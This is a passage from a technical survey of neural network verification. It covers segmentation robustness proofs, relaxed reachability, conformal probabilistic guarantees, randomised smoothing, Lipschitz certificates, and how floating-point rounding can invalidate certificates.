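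Sometimes the rest of the system uses only a few points from the map. *Verification of Semantic Key Point Detection for Aircraft Pose Estimation* (Kouvaros, Leofante and colleagues, 2023) studies a Boeing prototype that estimates an aircraft's position and orientation during landing. Its U-Net produces one map for each of 16 key points on the runway, such as the corners, and the system takes the pixel with the highest value in each map. The property requires all 16 points to stay on the same pixels. Kouvaros and colleagues checked this property on 20 images with Venus, which uses bound propagation and branch and bound, and allowed three hours per case.

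| Disturbance | Size | Robust | Non-robust | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | ±0.00005 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Brightness | ±0.0005 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Brightness | ±0.05 | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| Contrast | ±0.005 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Contrast | ±0.05 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Independent noise in every pixel | 10⁻⁸ | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent noise in every pixel | 0.001 | 0 | 8 | 12 |

Brightness and contrast each change the whole image through one variable, and Venus decided every case. Independent noise has 12,544 variables, one for each pixel of the 112 × 112 image. At the larger noise level, Venus proved no images robust but found counterexamples for eight. Limiting the noise to small areas around the key points made proofs possible again. With areas of size 2 and noise of 0.01, all the images were robust, but with areas of size 64 none were.

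Checking 16 points doesn't save many comparisons, because the value at each point must exceed those at 12,543 other pixels in its map. However, a failure has a clear meaning for the landing system. A shift of one pixel violates the property just as a jump to the other side of the runway does. The original photographs are 4000 × 3096 pixels, so one pixel in the reduced image covers about 36 × 28 original pixels. To determine whether such a shift matters, the verifier would also have to include the position calculation in its analysis and bound the error in the aircraft's estimated position.

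## Making segmentation proofs finish in reasonable time

In the VGG19 runs described earlier, solving linear programs (LPs) for the ReLU and max pooling layers took up nearly all the running time. A segmentation network can need even more LPs because its last layers work on images upsampled back to full size. *Robustness Verification of Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks Using Relaxed Reachability* proposes an analysis that skips some of the LPs and a choice of layers that require fewer.

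### Skipping some of the linear programs

Before a ReLU layer, the verifier estimates every pixel's range with simple arithmetic, as it does for classifiers. The ordinary triangle method then solves two LPs for each pixel whose estimated range crosses zero, one for the lower bound and one for the upper. Relaxed reachability solves LPs for only some of these pixels and keeps the estimates for the others.

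The user sets the share of linear programs (LPs) to skip, called the relaxation factor. At 0, the verifier skips none, so the result is the same as with the ordinary triangle method. At 0.5 it skips half, and at 1 it skips them all. NNV's default is 0, according to VeriVITAL's *Verification Methods*.

For factors between 0 and 1, the verifier needs a rule for choosing which pixels get LPs. *Neural Network Verification in Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems (CPS)* (Johnson, 2024) lists four versions of the method in NNV: random, range, area and bound. The range rule starts with the pixels that have the widest estimated ranges. The area rule starts with the largest triangles, where the area for bounds l and u is ½ × |l| × u. For example, the ranges from −9 to 1 and from −5 to 5 are equally wide, but their triangles have areas of 4.5 and 12.5. The bound rule uses the size of the individual bounds.

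The method is sound whichever pixels the verifier chooses. An estimated range always contains the true range, so the triangle over the estimated range contains the triangle over the true one. Both triangles follow the ReLU's graph along their lower sides. The upper side is a straight line between two points on that graph, and moving the points further apart never lowers the line. The relaxed set therefore still contains every output the network can produce.

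### An example with four pixels

Suppose the current star has two weights, α₁ and α₂, each between −1 and 1, and an earlier layer has added the constraint α₁ + α₂ ≤ 0. The next ReLU layer receives four pixels:

- A = 3α₁ + 3α₂ + 2
- B = α₁ + α₂ + 1
- C = 2α₁ − 2α₂ + 1
- D = α₁ + α₂ − 1

The estimates ignore the constraint that links the weights, while the LPs take it into account.

| Pixel | Estimated range | Triangle area | Range from LPs | Triangle area |
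|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −4 to 8 | 16 | −4 to 2 | 4 |
| B | −1 to 3 | 1.5 | −1 to 1 | 0.5 |
| C | −3 to 5 | 7.5 | −3 to 5 | 7.5 |
| D | −3 to 1 | 1.5 | −3 to −1 | 0 |
| Total | | 26.5 | | 12 |

With a factor of 1, the verifier solves no LPs and the triangles have a total area of 26.5. With a factor of 0, it solves eight LPs and reduces the total to 12. With a factor of 0.5 and the area rule, it solves four LPs, two each for pixels A and C, and reduces the total to 14.5. Half of the LPs therefore achieve 83% of the possible reduction. Choosing two pixels at random would give an average total of 19.25.

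All of the improvement comes from A. The LPs for C change nothing, because C reaches its extremes at weights that already satisfy the constraint. B or D would have been a better choice than C, but the verifier would have to solve their LPs to establish that. The area rule shows how much surplus a triangle might contain, which only roughly predicts how much an LP will remove.

### What the saving costs in later layers

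D is always negative, so its ReLU outputs zero. Solving the LPs would have shown this, and the verifier would not have needed a triangle. With the estimate alone, the verifier treats D as undecided, adds a new weight with three constraints, and allows outputs of up to 0.5. In a network that processes images, the new weight also needs a generator image. Skipping LPs in one layer can therefore make the LPs in later layers larger and increase memory use.

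Loose estimates also add up from layer to layer. In the absolute-value network from the first section, the relaxed outputs p and q each lie between 0 and 1, and their constraints imply p + q ≤ 1. Suppose a further neuron receives p + q − 1.5. Its input is at most −0.5, so its output is always zero, and an LP can prove this. Estimating from the separate ranges gives an upper bound of 0.5, so the verifier adds another unnecessary triangle.

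A proof found with any factor is a complete proof, so a user can start with a factor of 1 and lower it only for images where too many pixels remain unknown.

The time saved depends on how much of the analysis time the ReLU layers take. Tran, Pal and colleagues report a significant reduction for networks where these layers take most of the time, including classifiers. VGG19 would benefit less. In the run described earlier, its ReLU layers took 75.6 of 196 seconds, so halving their time would save at most 19% of the total. Max pooling took most of the rest. If the network had used average pooling, which needs no LPs, halving the ReLU time would have saved about 46%.

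Full relaxation can also make verification much faster on small networks. When NNV's developers tested 90 properties of the ACAS Xu networks, full relaxation was the only star method that ran faster than MATLAB's own verifier.

### Layers that leave less to bound

Tran, Pal and colleagues found that networks were accurate, more robust and easier to verify when they combined average pooling to shrink the image, transposed convolution to enlarge it again, and as few ReLU layers as possible.

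The verifier needs no LPs for average pooling or transposed convolution, because both are linear. Shrinking the image also makes the ReLU layers in the middle of the network smaller. If a network uses dilated convolution instead, all its ReLU layers may be full size.

Average pooling can also make a network more robust to attacks on a few pixels. If one pixel varies by 2 in either direction, the average of its 2 × 2 region varies by only 0.5. A max pooling layer can pass on the whole change. This advantage disappears when all the pixels change together, as when the whole image becomes brighter.

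The networks in the 2023 benchmark by Pal and colleagues can be used to estimate the size of these effects. Both 21-layer MNIST networks come from the 2021 study. The table gives the number of ReLU inputs for one channel, assuming that each pooling layer halves the image's height and width, each transposed convolution doubles them, and other layers leave them unchanged.

| Network | Pooling and transposed convolution | ReLU layers | ReLU inputs per channel | Pixel accuracy | Mean IoU |
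|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 16 layers | no | 2 | 1,568 | 96.9% | 0.84 |
| MNIST, 21 layers | no | 3 | 2,352 | 96.9% | 0.83 |
| MNIST, 21 layers | yes | 3 | 1,029 | 97.3% | 0.87 |
| M2NIST, 24 layers | no | 5 | 26,880 | 97.9% | 0.73 |
| M2NIST, 22 layers | yes | 8 | 20,832 | 98.0% | 0.75 |
| M2NIST, 24 layers | yes | 4 | 7,392 | 97.1% | 0.83 |

On MNIST, the 21-layer network with pooling has 56% fewer ReLU inputs than the one without, and it is slightly more accurate. It also has fewer ReLU inputs than the 16-layer network, which has one fewer ReLU layer. The number of ReLU layers therefore doesn't fully measure the work, since a full-size layer takes 16 times as much as one after two rounds of pooling.

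The position of the ReLU layers matters for the same reason. The 22-layer M2NIST network applies a ReLU after each of its two transposed convolutions, which enlarge the image again. These two ReLU layers account for 6,720 of the network's 20,832 ReLU inputs. The 24-layer network with pooling applies no ReLU once it starts enlarging the image.

If the estimates left every pixel undecided and each LP took 0.01 seconds, the M2NIST network without pooling would need about nine minutes per channel, compared with two and a half minutes for the 24-layer network with pooling. Using the network with pooling would save more time than a relaxation factor of 0.5, without making the computed set looser.

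The accuracy figures support the finding less clearly. Of the three M2NIST networks, the 24-layer one with pooling has the best IoU but the lowest pixel accuracy. The networks also differ in several ways, so the comparison can't separate the effect of pooling from that of having fewer ReLUs.

Networks with so few ReLU layers may also not be good enough for harder images. The first four convolutions of the 21-layer MNIST network without pooling have no ReLU between them, so they compute only a linear function of the image. Pal and colleagues note that digits are comparatively easy to segment because they are well separated, with little clutter. In a street scene, a distant pedestrian covering 50 pixels would shrink to about three after two rounds of 2 × 2 pooling. U-Nets recover such detail with skip connections, and researchers have verified two U-Nets for practical tasks.

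### A network for kidney scans

Stuart and Duggirala use TensorStars to propagate sets of three-dimensional scans through a U-Net, dividing the work between a GPU and CPU cores. Convolutions suit the GPU because they apply the same arithmetic to the centre and to every generator. The linear programs have less regular structure, so they suit CPU cores, which can solve many of them in parallel because each is a separate problem.

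Faster convolutions help most when the set has many generators. In the VGG19 run, which started with a single generator, the linear layers together took only 3% of the time. Each ReLU layer adds generators, and the verifier has to apply every later convolution in a U-Net to all of them, so linear layers can take a much larger share of the time in a large segmentation network.

The kidney result in the previous section took 15 hours for one scan of 32 × 32 × 32 voxels. The input set allowed strong darkening, but only within a one-unit range, from 50 to 51 units. A proof for any darkening from 0 to 51 units would have to cover a range 51 times as wide, either in one large set or in many small ones.

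Larger scans would need more computation. Doubling the resolution in each direction multiplies the number of voxels by eight, along with the size of every generator and ReLU layer. A single 512 × 512 pixel slice, a common format for medical scans, has eight times as many values as the whole reduced scan.

### A network for landing aircraft

Kouvaros and colleagues analysed a Boeing landing system with millions of parameters. Their verifier, Venus, doesn't use star sets. It decided every brightness and contrast case but timed out on 12 of the 20 images at the larger noise level.

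The number of variables helps explain the difference. A change in brightness adds the same number b to every pixel, so each input to the first ReLU layer depends on b alone. If the bounds over the full range of b are too loose, a verifier can divide the range into 100 short intervals and check each one. With independent noise in all 12,544 pixels, even halving each pixel's range would produce 2¹²⁵⁴⁴ boxes.

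The brightness proofs cover a useful range. Sixteen of the 20 images provably withstood a change of 0.05, which is about 13 grey levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual. On the same scale, the noise level of 0.001 is only a quarter of a grey level, yet Venus found violations on eight images. Better verification methods could help only with the 12 that timed out, because the violations rule out proofs for the other eight.

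A brightness proof does not cover shadows, rain on the lens or a change in the camera's position. The user can also describe some of these with a few variables, but has to choose the description in advance.

### Where worst-case proofs still finish

The completed analyses cover small images, and most of them allow only a small or simple disturbance.

| Study | Image size | Disturbance | Outcome |
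|---|---|---|---|
| Pal and colleagues | 28 × 28 | one to five pixels darkened by one grey level | almost every pixel proved robust |
| Johnson | 28 × 56 | four pixels taken to brightness 0 | finished in about 20 s |
| Stuart and Duggirala | 32 × 32 × 32 | centre of one layer darkened by 50 to 51 units | every voxel decided in 15 hours |
| Kouvaros and colleagues | 112 × 112 | brightness changed by up to 0.05 | all 20 images decided, with a limit of 3 hours each |
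| Kouvaros and colleagues | 112 × 112 | independent noise of 10⁻⁸ in every pixel | all 20 images proved robust |
| Kouvaros and colleagues | 112 × 112 | independent noise of 0.001 in every pixel | 8 violations, 12 timeouts |

Johnson's example comes from the 2021 study and uses a 21-layer network with a mean IoU of 0.87. The attack adds a multiple α of a fixed noise image to the input, so all four pixels depend on one variable. Johnson doesn't give the range of α, so we can't tell how wide a set was covered in the 20 seconds.

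The same talk describes a larger case from an underwater vehicle that uses sonar to look for pipes and cables. Its SegNet segmentation network processes sonar images of 100 × 512 pixels. Johnson's group trained it on synthetic images and then proved, across a test set of real sonar data, that no adversarial disturbance of a certain size exists. They did not disclose that size, so the proofs could cover realistic sonar noise or only changes too small to measure.

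Verification quickly becomes computationally demanding when every pixel can change independently, even for images of digits. The segmentation tutorial for NNV uses a 64 × 84 M2NIST image in which each pixel can vary by 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 1.3 grey levels. It sets the relaxation factor to 0.5 to keep the analysis manageable. The input set needs 5,376 generators, one per pixel. By the output layer, each generator has 59,136 entries, one for each class at each pixel. Storing these generators in double precision would take about 2.5 GB, not counting those that the ReLU layers add.

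Relaxation can't reduce this figure, because it avoids solving some LPs but keeps the generators. According to the NNV tutorial, the worst-case tools, α,β-CROWN and the star method, both ran out of memory on a group of larger models that includes a street-scene network with 720 × 960 pixels and 12 classes. One generator at the output of that network takes 66 MB, so a thousand would take 66 GB. The group also includes a 64 × 84 digit network with 6.8 million parameters, so the analysis can run out of memory even when the image is small.

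The 1024 × 1024 pixel street scenes that Massena and colleagues certified are an exception, because their method never computes a reachable set. But the method requires a network built to respond only weakly to input changes, so it can't certify an existing network that lacks a known limit on its sensitivity. For large existing networks, *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) combines sampling with conformal inference, a statistical method that gives a guarantee that holds with a stated probability.

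## Giving a probability where a worst-case proof is out of reach

Worst-case tools run out of memory on many large segmentation networks. For these networks, a user can settle for a weaker, probabilistic guarantee, which holds with some probability for an input drawn at random from a set, rather than for every input in the set. The user has to state the distribution from which the input is drawn.

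A guarantee based on sampling has two numbers, a coverage and a confidence. The coverage is the probability that the network's output for a random input lies in the computed set. The confidence is the probability that the sampling produced a set with at least that coverage, since an unlucky sample can make the set too small. With a coverage of 0.9999 and a confidence of 0.999999, at most one run in a million would return a set that misses the output for more than one in 10,000 random inputs.

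An attacker need not draw inputs from the stated distribution. A network that fails on 0.001% of the input set can still satisfy a coverage guarantee of 0.9999, but an attacker who finds those failures can trigger one every time. Probabilistic guarantees therefore suit non-adversarial disturbances, such as sensor noise, and only if the stated distribution resembles the real one.

### From samples to a guarantee

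The group that develops NNV obtains probabilistic guarantees from conformal inference, which uses a random sample to bound future draws. The verifier runs the network on m random inputs from the set and measures how far each output deviates from a fixed centre. It takes the ℓ-th smallest deviation as the bound, with ℓ close to m.

Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, in *Scaling Data-Driven Probabilistic Robustness Analysis for Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks* (2025), use m = 200,000 and ℓ = 199,998, so the bound is the third-largest deviation in the sample. Consider the ten-thousandth of all inputs that have the largest deviations. The bound covers less than 0.9999 of the inputs only if at most two samples came from this group. On average, 20 of 200,000 samples do. The probability of two or fewer is about

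e⁻²⁰ × (1 + 20 + 20²/2) = 4.6 × 10⁻⁷,

so the confidence is above 0.999999.

The general rule comes from replacing each deviation with the share of all inputs whose deviation is no larger. If the deviations vary continuously, this share is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, whatever the network's layers or size. The coverage of the bound is then the ℓ-th smallest of m uniform random numbers, which follows a Beta(ℓ, m + 1 − ℓ) distribution with mean ℓ/(m + 1). The confidence in a coverage of 1 − ε is the probability that a number from this distribution exceeds 1 − ε. The argument requires independent samples from the same distribution as the future inputs, and a centre and scale chosen without looking at those samples.

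*Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* tests the example on a network with 784 inputs, two outputs and 60 hidden layers of 100 neurons each. Of a million new random inputs, 13 gave outputs outside the computed set. The expected number, based on the mean of the Beta distribution, was 15.

Stronger guarantees need many more samples. A coverage of 0.999 with a confidence of 0.997 requires 8,000 samples, and a coverage of 0.999998 with a confidence just above 0.999999 requires about 8.5 million. The default in NNV's *Conformal Prediction Setup* is 0.99 for both coverage and confidence. For that, 459 samples would be enough if the bound were the largest sampled deviation. At that setting, one random disturbance in 100 may still produce an output outside the set.

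### One deviation for all the outputs

It might seem simpler to bound each output of a segmentation network separately. The network for 128 × 128 images with 11 classes has 180,224 outputs. If each bound fails with probability 10⁻⁴, the probability that at least one fails is at most the sum,

180,224 × 10⁻⁴ = 18.

The sum is useless as an upper bound, because no probability exceeds 1. To bring it down to 10⁻⁴, each bound would need a failure probability of at most 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. With the third-largest deviation as the bound, that would take about 36 billion samples.

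Hashemi's group avoids the sum by measuring the deviation of the whole output with a single number. From a separate training sample, the verifier computes the mean cₖ of each output component k and its largest distance τₖ from that mean. The deviation of a new output y is the largest value of |yₖ − cₖ|/τₖ over all k. If the deviation is at most a bound R, every yₖ lies between cₖ − Rτₖ and cₖ + Rτₖ, so one guarantee on the deviation covers every component.

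For example, suppose two outputs have means of 2 and 5 and largest training distances of 0.5 and 1. If R is 1.2, their ranges are 1.4 to 2.6 and 3.8 to 6.2. But R depends on the output that strays furthest, so a few erratic pixels can widen the ranges of millions of others.

### Tightening the set with a surrogate

A surrogate is a simpler model that imitates the network on the input set. NNV's *Probabilistic Verification Theory* describes how the NeurIPS 2025 paper by Hashemi's group uses one:

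1. Run the network on random disturbed images, and find the few directions in which its outputs vary most.
2. Train a small ReLU network to predict the position along these directions from the weights of the disturbance.
3. Compute the small network's reachable set with star sets.
4. Run both networks on new random images, and use conformal inference to put a box around the difference between their outputs.
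5. Add every point in the box to every point in the star set.

The network's output is the surrogate's output plus the difference. The star set always contains the surrogate's output, and the box contains the difference with the stated probability. A poor surrogate makes the box larger but doesn't invalidate the guarantee.

Suppose one output ranges from 0 to 10 in the training sample, with a mean of 2, so its largest distance from the mean is 8. With R = 1.2, the plain method gives a range from −7.6 to 11.6. If a surrogate covers the range from 0 to 10 and is never wrong by more than 0.2 in training, the same R gives a range from −0.24 to 10.24, just over half as wide.

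The other 2025 paper, *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, needs no small network. Its method reduces the original network's output to its main directions, then moves the result to the nearest point in the convex hull of about 4,000 training outputs. The hull is a star set whose weights are nonnegative and sum to 1, so its extent is known from the start. Conformal inference is then needed only to bound the error from leaving out minor directions and from moving outputs that fall outside the hull. Finding the nearest point requires solving an LP. A least-squares version ran out of memory on a machine with 540 GB.

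The verifier decides whether a pixel is robust by comparing the separate ranges of its class scores. This ignores how the star set relates the scores to each other, so a robust pixel can be labelled unknown. Solving an LP over the full set could settle some of these pixels, but would take much more computation for an image with millions of scores.

### Results on large networks

*Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* reports results for 200 test images per dataset. The stated confidence is 0.997 throughout.

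| Images | Parameters | Class scores per image | Samples for the bound | Coverage | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung X-rays | 14.8 million | 262,144 | 8,000 | 0.999 | 5.6 min |
| OCTA-500 (blood vessels in the retina) | 5.5 million | 92,416 | 8,000 | 0.999 | 9.8 min |
| CamVid (street scenes) | 12.5 million | 8,294,400 | 8,000 | 0.999 | 18.3 min |
| Cityscapes (street scenes) | 65.9 million | 2,490,368 | 921 | 0.99 | 3.5 min |

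The Cityscapes run used the plain method without a surrogate, because adding one gave about the same result. NNV's segmentation tutorial gives shorter times for the other three datasets (4, 3.75 and 9 minutes). It also lists a digit network with 6.8 million parameters, which took 5.4 minutes at a coverage of 0.9999. The time depends mainly on how long the network takes to process the samples and hardly at all on the size of the disturbance. The samples are disturbed versions of one image, so the verifier has to start again for every new image. This makes the method too slow to run while a car is driving.

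To measure how loose the sets are, Hashemi's group drew a million random disturbances of one CamVid image. The attack darkened about 41,500 bright pixels, each in three channels, with a magnitude of 5/255. The computed ranges were on average 1.9 times as wide as those in the samples. About three of the million outputs fell outside the computed ranges, although a coverage of 0.999 would allow 1,000. The paper takes it as a sign of tightness that any fell outside. However, the bound by itself would miss about 250 in a million on average, so the final set is still considerably larger than necessary.

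That surplus gives little protection against an attacker. The disturbance in this test has about 124,000 independent variables. If a class score depended equally on all of them and the samples were uniform, an attacker who pushed every variable in the same direction would move the score about 610 standard deviations from its mean. Random samples would almost never move it by more than five, less than 1% as far. Real networks don't weigh all pixels equally, but random samples still become less informative about the worst case as the number of variables grows.

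*Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024) combines probabilistic and worst-case guarantees. Conformal prediction sets contain the true answer with a stated probability as long as nobody tampers with the input. To preserve this guarantee under attack, the method uses a worst-case verifier to bound the network's outputs for every input the attacker could produce, then enlarges the prediction sets accordingly. It works only for networks that a worst-case verifier can handle.

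Ordinary changes in the data can also weaken a conformal guarantee. In *Model-Agnostic Uncertainty-Aware Semantic Segmentation with Conformal Risk Guarantees for Scene Understanding*, Badjie, Cecílio and colleagues (2026) tested three recent vision models on street scenes from Lisbon. Conformal control of the error rate became less reliable when the images came from a different dataset, and they recommend continuous monitoring and recalibration.

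### Star sets with a probability attached

For smaller networks, a verifier can compute the probability of a violation without sampling. StarV uses the ProbStar, a star set whose weights follow a Gaussian distribution cut off at the limits of the set. Tran and colleagues pass it through the network by exact analysis. Each output star's probability is the Gaussian probability of the region defined by its constraints on the original weights. The probability of a violation is the sum of the probabilities of all pieces that lie in the forbidden region.

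The absolute-value network from the first section, with an input x between −1 and 1, violates the claim "y never exceeds 0.8" when x is above 0.8 or below −0.8. If x follows a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, each of these two ranges has a probability of 0.032, so the probability of a violation within the input set is 0.064. The analysis doesn't cover inputs outside this set, which have a probability of 0.046, so the probability of a violation over all possible inputs lies between 0.064 and 0.110.

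Tran and colleagues computed bounds for 90 cases of unsafe ACAS Xu networks in about 24 hours. One network violates property φ₂ with probability 9.07 × 10⁻⁶. The exact analysis produced 376,352 output sets, of which 80,621 were unsafe, and took 1,287 seconds on 16 cores. The tool nnenum found a counterexample in 1.6 seconds, so a user who only wants to know whether the network is safe does not need to compute the probability.

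StarV can save time by discarding every intermediate set with a probability below a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 10⁻⁵, the same case took 228 seconds, but StarV could only show that the probability lies between 3.9 × 10⁻⁶ and 0.054. The upper bound is about 6,000 times the exact value because StarV must count every discarded set as unsafe.

The exact figure for this network also disagrees with simulation. A probability of 9.07 × 10⁻⁶ should produce about 91 violations in 10 million random samples, but Tran and colleagues found four. Chance can't explain a gap this large. Either the two calculations used different distributions or one of them contains an error, and the paper doesn't discuss the discrepancy.

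*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) also computes guaranteed lower and upper bounds on such probabilities and refines them step by step. The method can check fairness as well as safety, for example whether a network gives two groups of people a favourable result equally often.

### Probabilities over time

Requirements for a closed-loop system often concern the order or timing of events. ProbStar Temporal Logic, part of StarV, expresses such requirements with two operators, "always" and "eventually", each over a limited number of steps. The verifier computes one or more ProbStars for each step and turns the requirement into constraints on the weights of the initial set.

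A simple example is a loop that halves its state at every step and starts at x = α, where α follows the same Gaussian distribution as before. The requirement "x always stays below 0.6" applies to every step, and here it holds exactly when α < 0.6. The requirement "x eventually comes within 0.1 of zero, in at most two steps" holds if |α| ≤ 0.1, |α| ≤ 0.2 or |α| ≤ 0.4. These three cases have probabilities of 0.16, 0.31 and 0.58, which add up to more than 1 because the cases overlap. The correct answer is 0.58, since the third case includes the other two. Accounting for such overlaps takes a lot of computation when the requirements are complicated, so StarV also has a faster method that gives only a lower and an upper bound on the probability.

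Tran and colleagues applied the logic to the cruise control benchmark with the 5 × 20 network. They computed a probability of 0.9512 that the loop meets its requirement, and it was the same for 10, 20, 30 and 50 steps. The longest computation took 29 seconds. An earlier tool, NeuroSymbolic, took 357 seconds and found that every run from the initial set meets the requirement with a wide margin.

The missing 4.9% is probably the part of the Gaussian that lies outside the initial set, since the two results would conflict if it were a risk of failure. Four quantities vary in this benchmark (the position and speed of each car), and four independent Gaussian variables all fall within 2.5 standard deviations of their means with probability 0.9512. If this explanation is right, the loop meets its requirement from every initial state considered, and the probability adds nothing to the worst-case proof.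 A user should always compare a figure like this with the probability of the input set.

StarV computes these probabilities only for networks with piecewise linear activations, such as ReLU, and plants with linear dynamics. The same logic has handled linear systems with up to 10,000 state variables when there is no network in the loop.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing works for large networks and gives a guarantee against every attack up to a certain size. It does this by replacing the network with a smoothed version, which adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, runs the original network on each copy, and gives every pixel the label it received most often.

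Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, and suppose that a pixel gets its label with probability at least τ. An attack of size r moves the centre of the noise by r. This can lower the label's probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(τ) − r/σ) at worst, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The label keeps its majority as long as this value is above one half, which means that

r < σΦ⁻¹(τ).

For example, with σ = 0.5 and τ = 0.95, the pixel withstands every attack smaller than 0.82, where size is again the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

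The verifier has to estimate τ from samples for every pixel. SegCertify, which Fischer and colleagues introduced in 2021, corrects its statistical tests so that the total probability of a wrong certificate stays below a limit such as 0.001. At that limit, the simplest correction allows each of the million pixels in a 1024 × 1024 image an error probability of about one in a billion. SegCertify gives no label to pixels that fail this test. AdaptiveCertify, a later variant, leaves fewer pixels undecided.

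Hashemi's group compared both with conformal inference on Cityscapes. The table gives the share of pixels without a certificate.

| Noise σ | Threshold τ | Attack size | SegCertify | AdaptiveCertify | Conformal inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 7% | 5% | 0.064% |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.34 | 26% | 15% | 0.071% |
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.41 | 12% | 9% | 0.073% |
| 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 39% | 28% | 0.076% |

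Conformal inference addresses a much easier problem than smoothing, even though its figures look hundreds of times better. Its guarantee covers a random image within the attack size, whereas smoothing covers every such image. A Cityscapes image has 6.3 million values, and a uniform random disturbance of size 0.82 changes each of them by only about 0.08 grey levels, so it is unsurprising that a network's labels stay the same. An attacker could use a disturbance of the same size to change 100 values by 21 levels each.

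One clear advantage of conformal inference, noted in NNV's documentation, is that its guarantee applies to the original network, while a smoothing certificate applies only to the smoothed one. The certificate therefore doesn't cover a system that runs the original network once per image, and a system that uses the smoothed network has to process dozens of noisy copies of every image.

### Limits on how fast the output can change

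The Lipschitz method of Massena and colleagues also covers every attack up to a certain size, but without noise, samples or a chance of error. A network has Lipschitz constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. To make a pixel's second-highest class score overtake its highest, an attacker has to close the gap M between them. The smallest change that does this moves each score by M/2, and the size of that change is M/√2. The attack on the image must therefore be at least

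M/(√2 L).

With L = 1 and a gap of 0.2, the pixel withstands every attack smaller than 0.14.

For an ordinary network, L is hard to compute and may be very large. Massena and colleagues train a network whose linear layers can't enlarge the difference between two inputs, so multiplying the limits of the individual layers gives a useful upper bound on L. They use DeepLabV3, a convolutional design, because the standard attention layers in many newer vision models have no such limit.

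They compared this network with SegCertify, which ran on an ordinary DeepLabV3 network trained with noise. Certified accuracy is the share of pixels that provably keep their correct label, counting undecided pixels as wrong.

| Attack size | Method | Runs of the network per image | Certified accuracy | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Lipschitz bound | 1 | 81.8% | 0.1 s |
| 0.10 | SegCertify | 60 | 53.5% | 59.8 s |
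| 0.10 | SegCertify | 80 | 83.1% | 62.1 s |
| 0.17 | Lipschitz bound | 1 | 77.3% | 0.1 s |
| 0.17 | SegCertify | 60 | 38.9% | 60.3 s |
| 0.17 | SegCertify | 120 | 84.8% | 63.3 s |

SegCertify certifies far fewer pixels with 60 samples, because it needs more to pass its strict tests. With 80 or 120 samples it does better than the Lipschitz bound, but takes about 600 times as long. The comparison isn't perfectly even, since SegCertify ran on only 100 images and the Lipschitz results cover the whole test set.

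SegCertify's lead could come from a tighter certificate or from a more accurate network. To find out which, Massena and colleagues ran SegCertify and the Lipschitz bound on the same Lipschitz network, using 128 × 128 photographs of pets. SegCertify needed more than 1,000 samples per image to certify more than the Lipschitz bound did, and it was about 2,000 times slower. For small sample sizes, its lead on street scenes therefore comes from the better accuracy of an unrestricted network.

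They also attacked the Lipschitz network with three published methods. Its accuracy under attack never fell below the certified accuracy, and the gap between the two widened as the attacks grew. The certificate assumes an attacker can produce any change in the output up to the permitted size, although many such changes correspond to no real image. The attacks may also have missed the worst case, so the true worst-case accuracy lies between the two figures.

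## Checking that a proof holds for the deployed system

The proofs in the previous sections assume that the network computes with real numbers, the plant follows its equations exactly and the inputs lie in the stated set. The deployed system runs the network in rounded arithmetic on a particular processor, controls a real vehicle and gets its inputs from sensors. The verifier can also contain bugs. A certificate can fail for any of these reasons even if the method behind it is sound.

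### Rounding errors

Computers usually store real numbers in floating-point format, which keeps a fixed number of digits. They round the result of each operation to fit, so the order of operations can affect the final result. In double precision, which keeps about 16 decimal digits, 2⁵³ + 1 rounds to 2⁵³, so (2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ gives 0, while (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 gives 1. Processors and software libraries add the terms of a convolution in different orders, so the same network can give slightly different scores for the same image.

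Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used these differences to find images that a verifier had wrongly certified. The verifier was MIPVerify, a complete tool that uses linear programs in which some variables must be whole numbers. Their search has three steps:

1. Darken an image until MIPVerify only just certifies it. Darkening it by another ten-millionth would make the proof fail.
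2. Use MIPVerify to find the image in the certified set that comes closest to a wrong label.
3. Make tiny random changes to that image without leaving the set, run the real program each time, and keep the changes that bring it closer to a wrong label.

They tried this on 32 handwritten digits and 32 CIFAR-10 photographs, with five implementations of convolution in PyTorch. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found an image in the certified set that the network misclassified. The Winograd algorithm, which is faster than the others but has larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 82.

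These images are at the edge of what MIPVerify would certify. Rounding errors are less likely to matter for an ordinary image with a comfortable margin. A verifier with looser bounds can also leave such a margin by accident. For example, CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original digits but none of the darkened ones. The margin offers no protection if the attacker can design the network. Jia and Rinard built a small network for which CROWN's certificate was wrong on all five implementations.

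### Why outward rounding isn't enough

Some verifiers allow for their own rounding errors by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so the resulting interval always contains the exact real-number result. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) proves that this interval may still miss the result that the deployed program computes.

Suppose a neuron sums 512 ones, 2⁵³ and −2⁵³. A verifier that adds them in this order gets exactly 512. A program that starts with 2⁵³, then adds the ones and finally −2⁵³, loses each 1 to rounding and gets 0, which is far outside the verifier's interval.

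Szász and colleagues used sums like this to trigger backdoors in a digit classifier. One version labelled 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit. Another, run in PyTorch on a graphics processor, labelled 0.11% correctly when it processed images one at a time and 98.11% when it processed them in batches of ten.

They then ran eight verifiers in ten configurations. All ten missed the backdoor that depends on precision and the hardest of the three that depend on the order of operations, but found the easiest of those three. The hardest one never became active in the eight environments they tried, so it is less of a danger in practice than the others. Someone has to plant these backdoors, so they are mainly a concern for users who receive a network from a supplier they don't trust.

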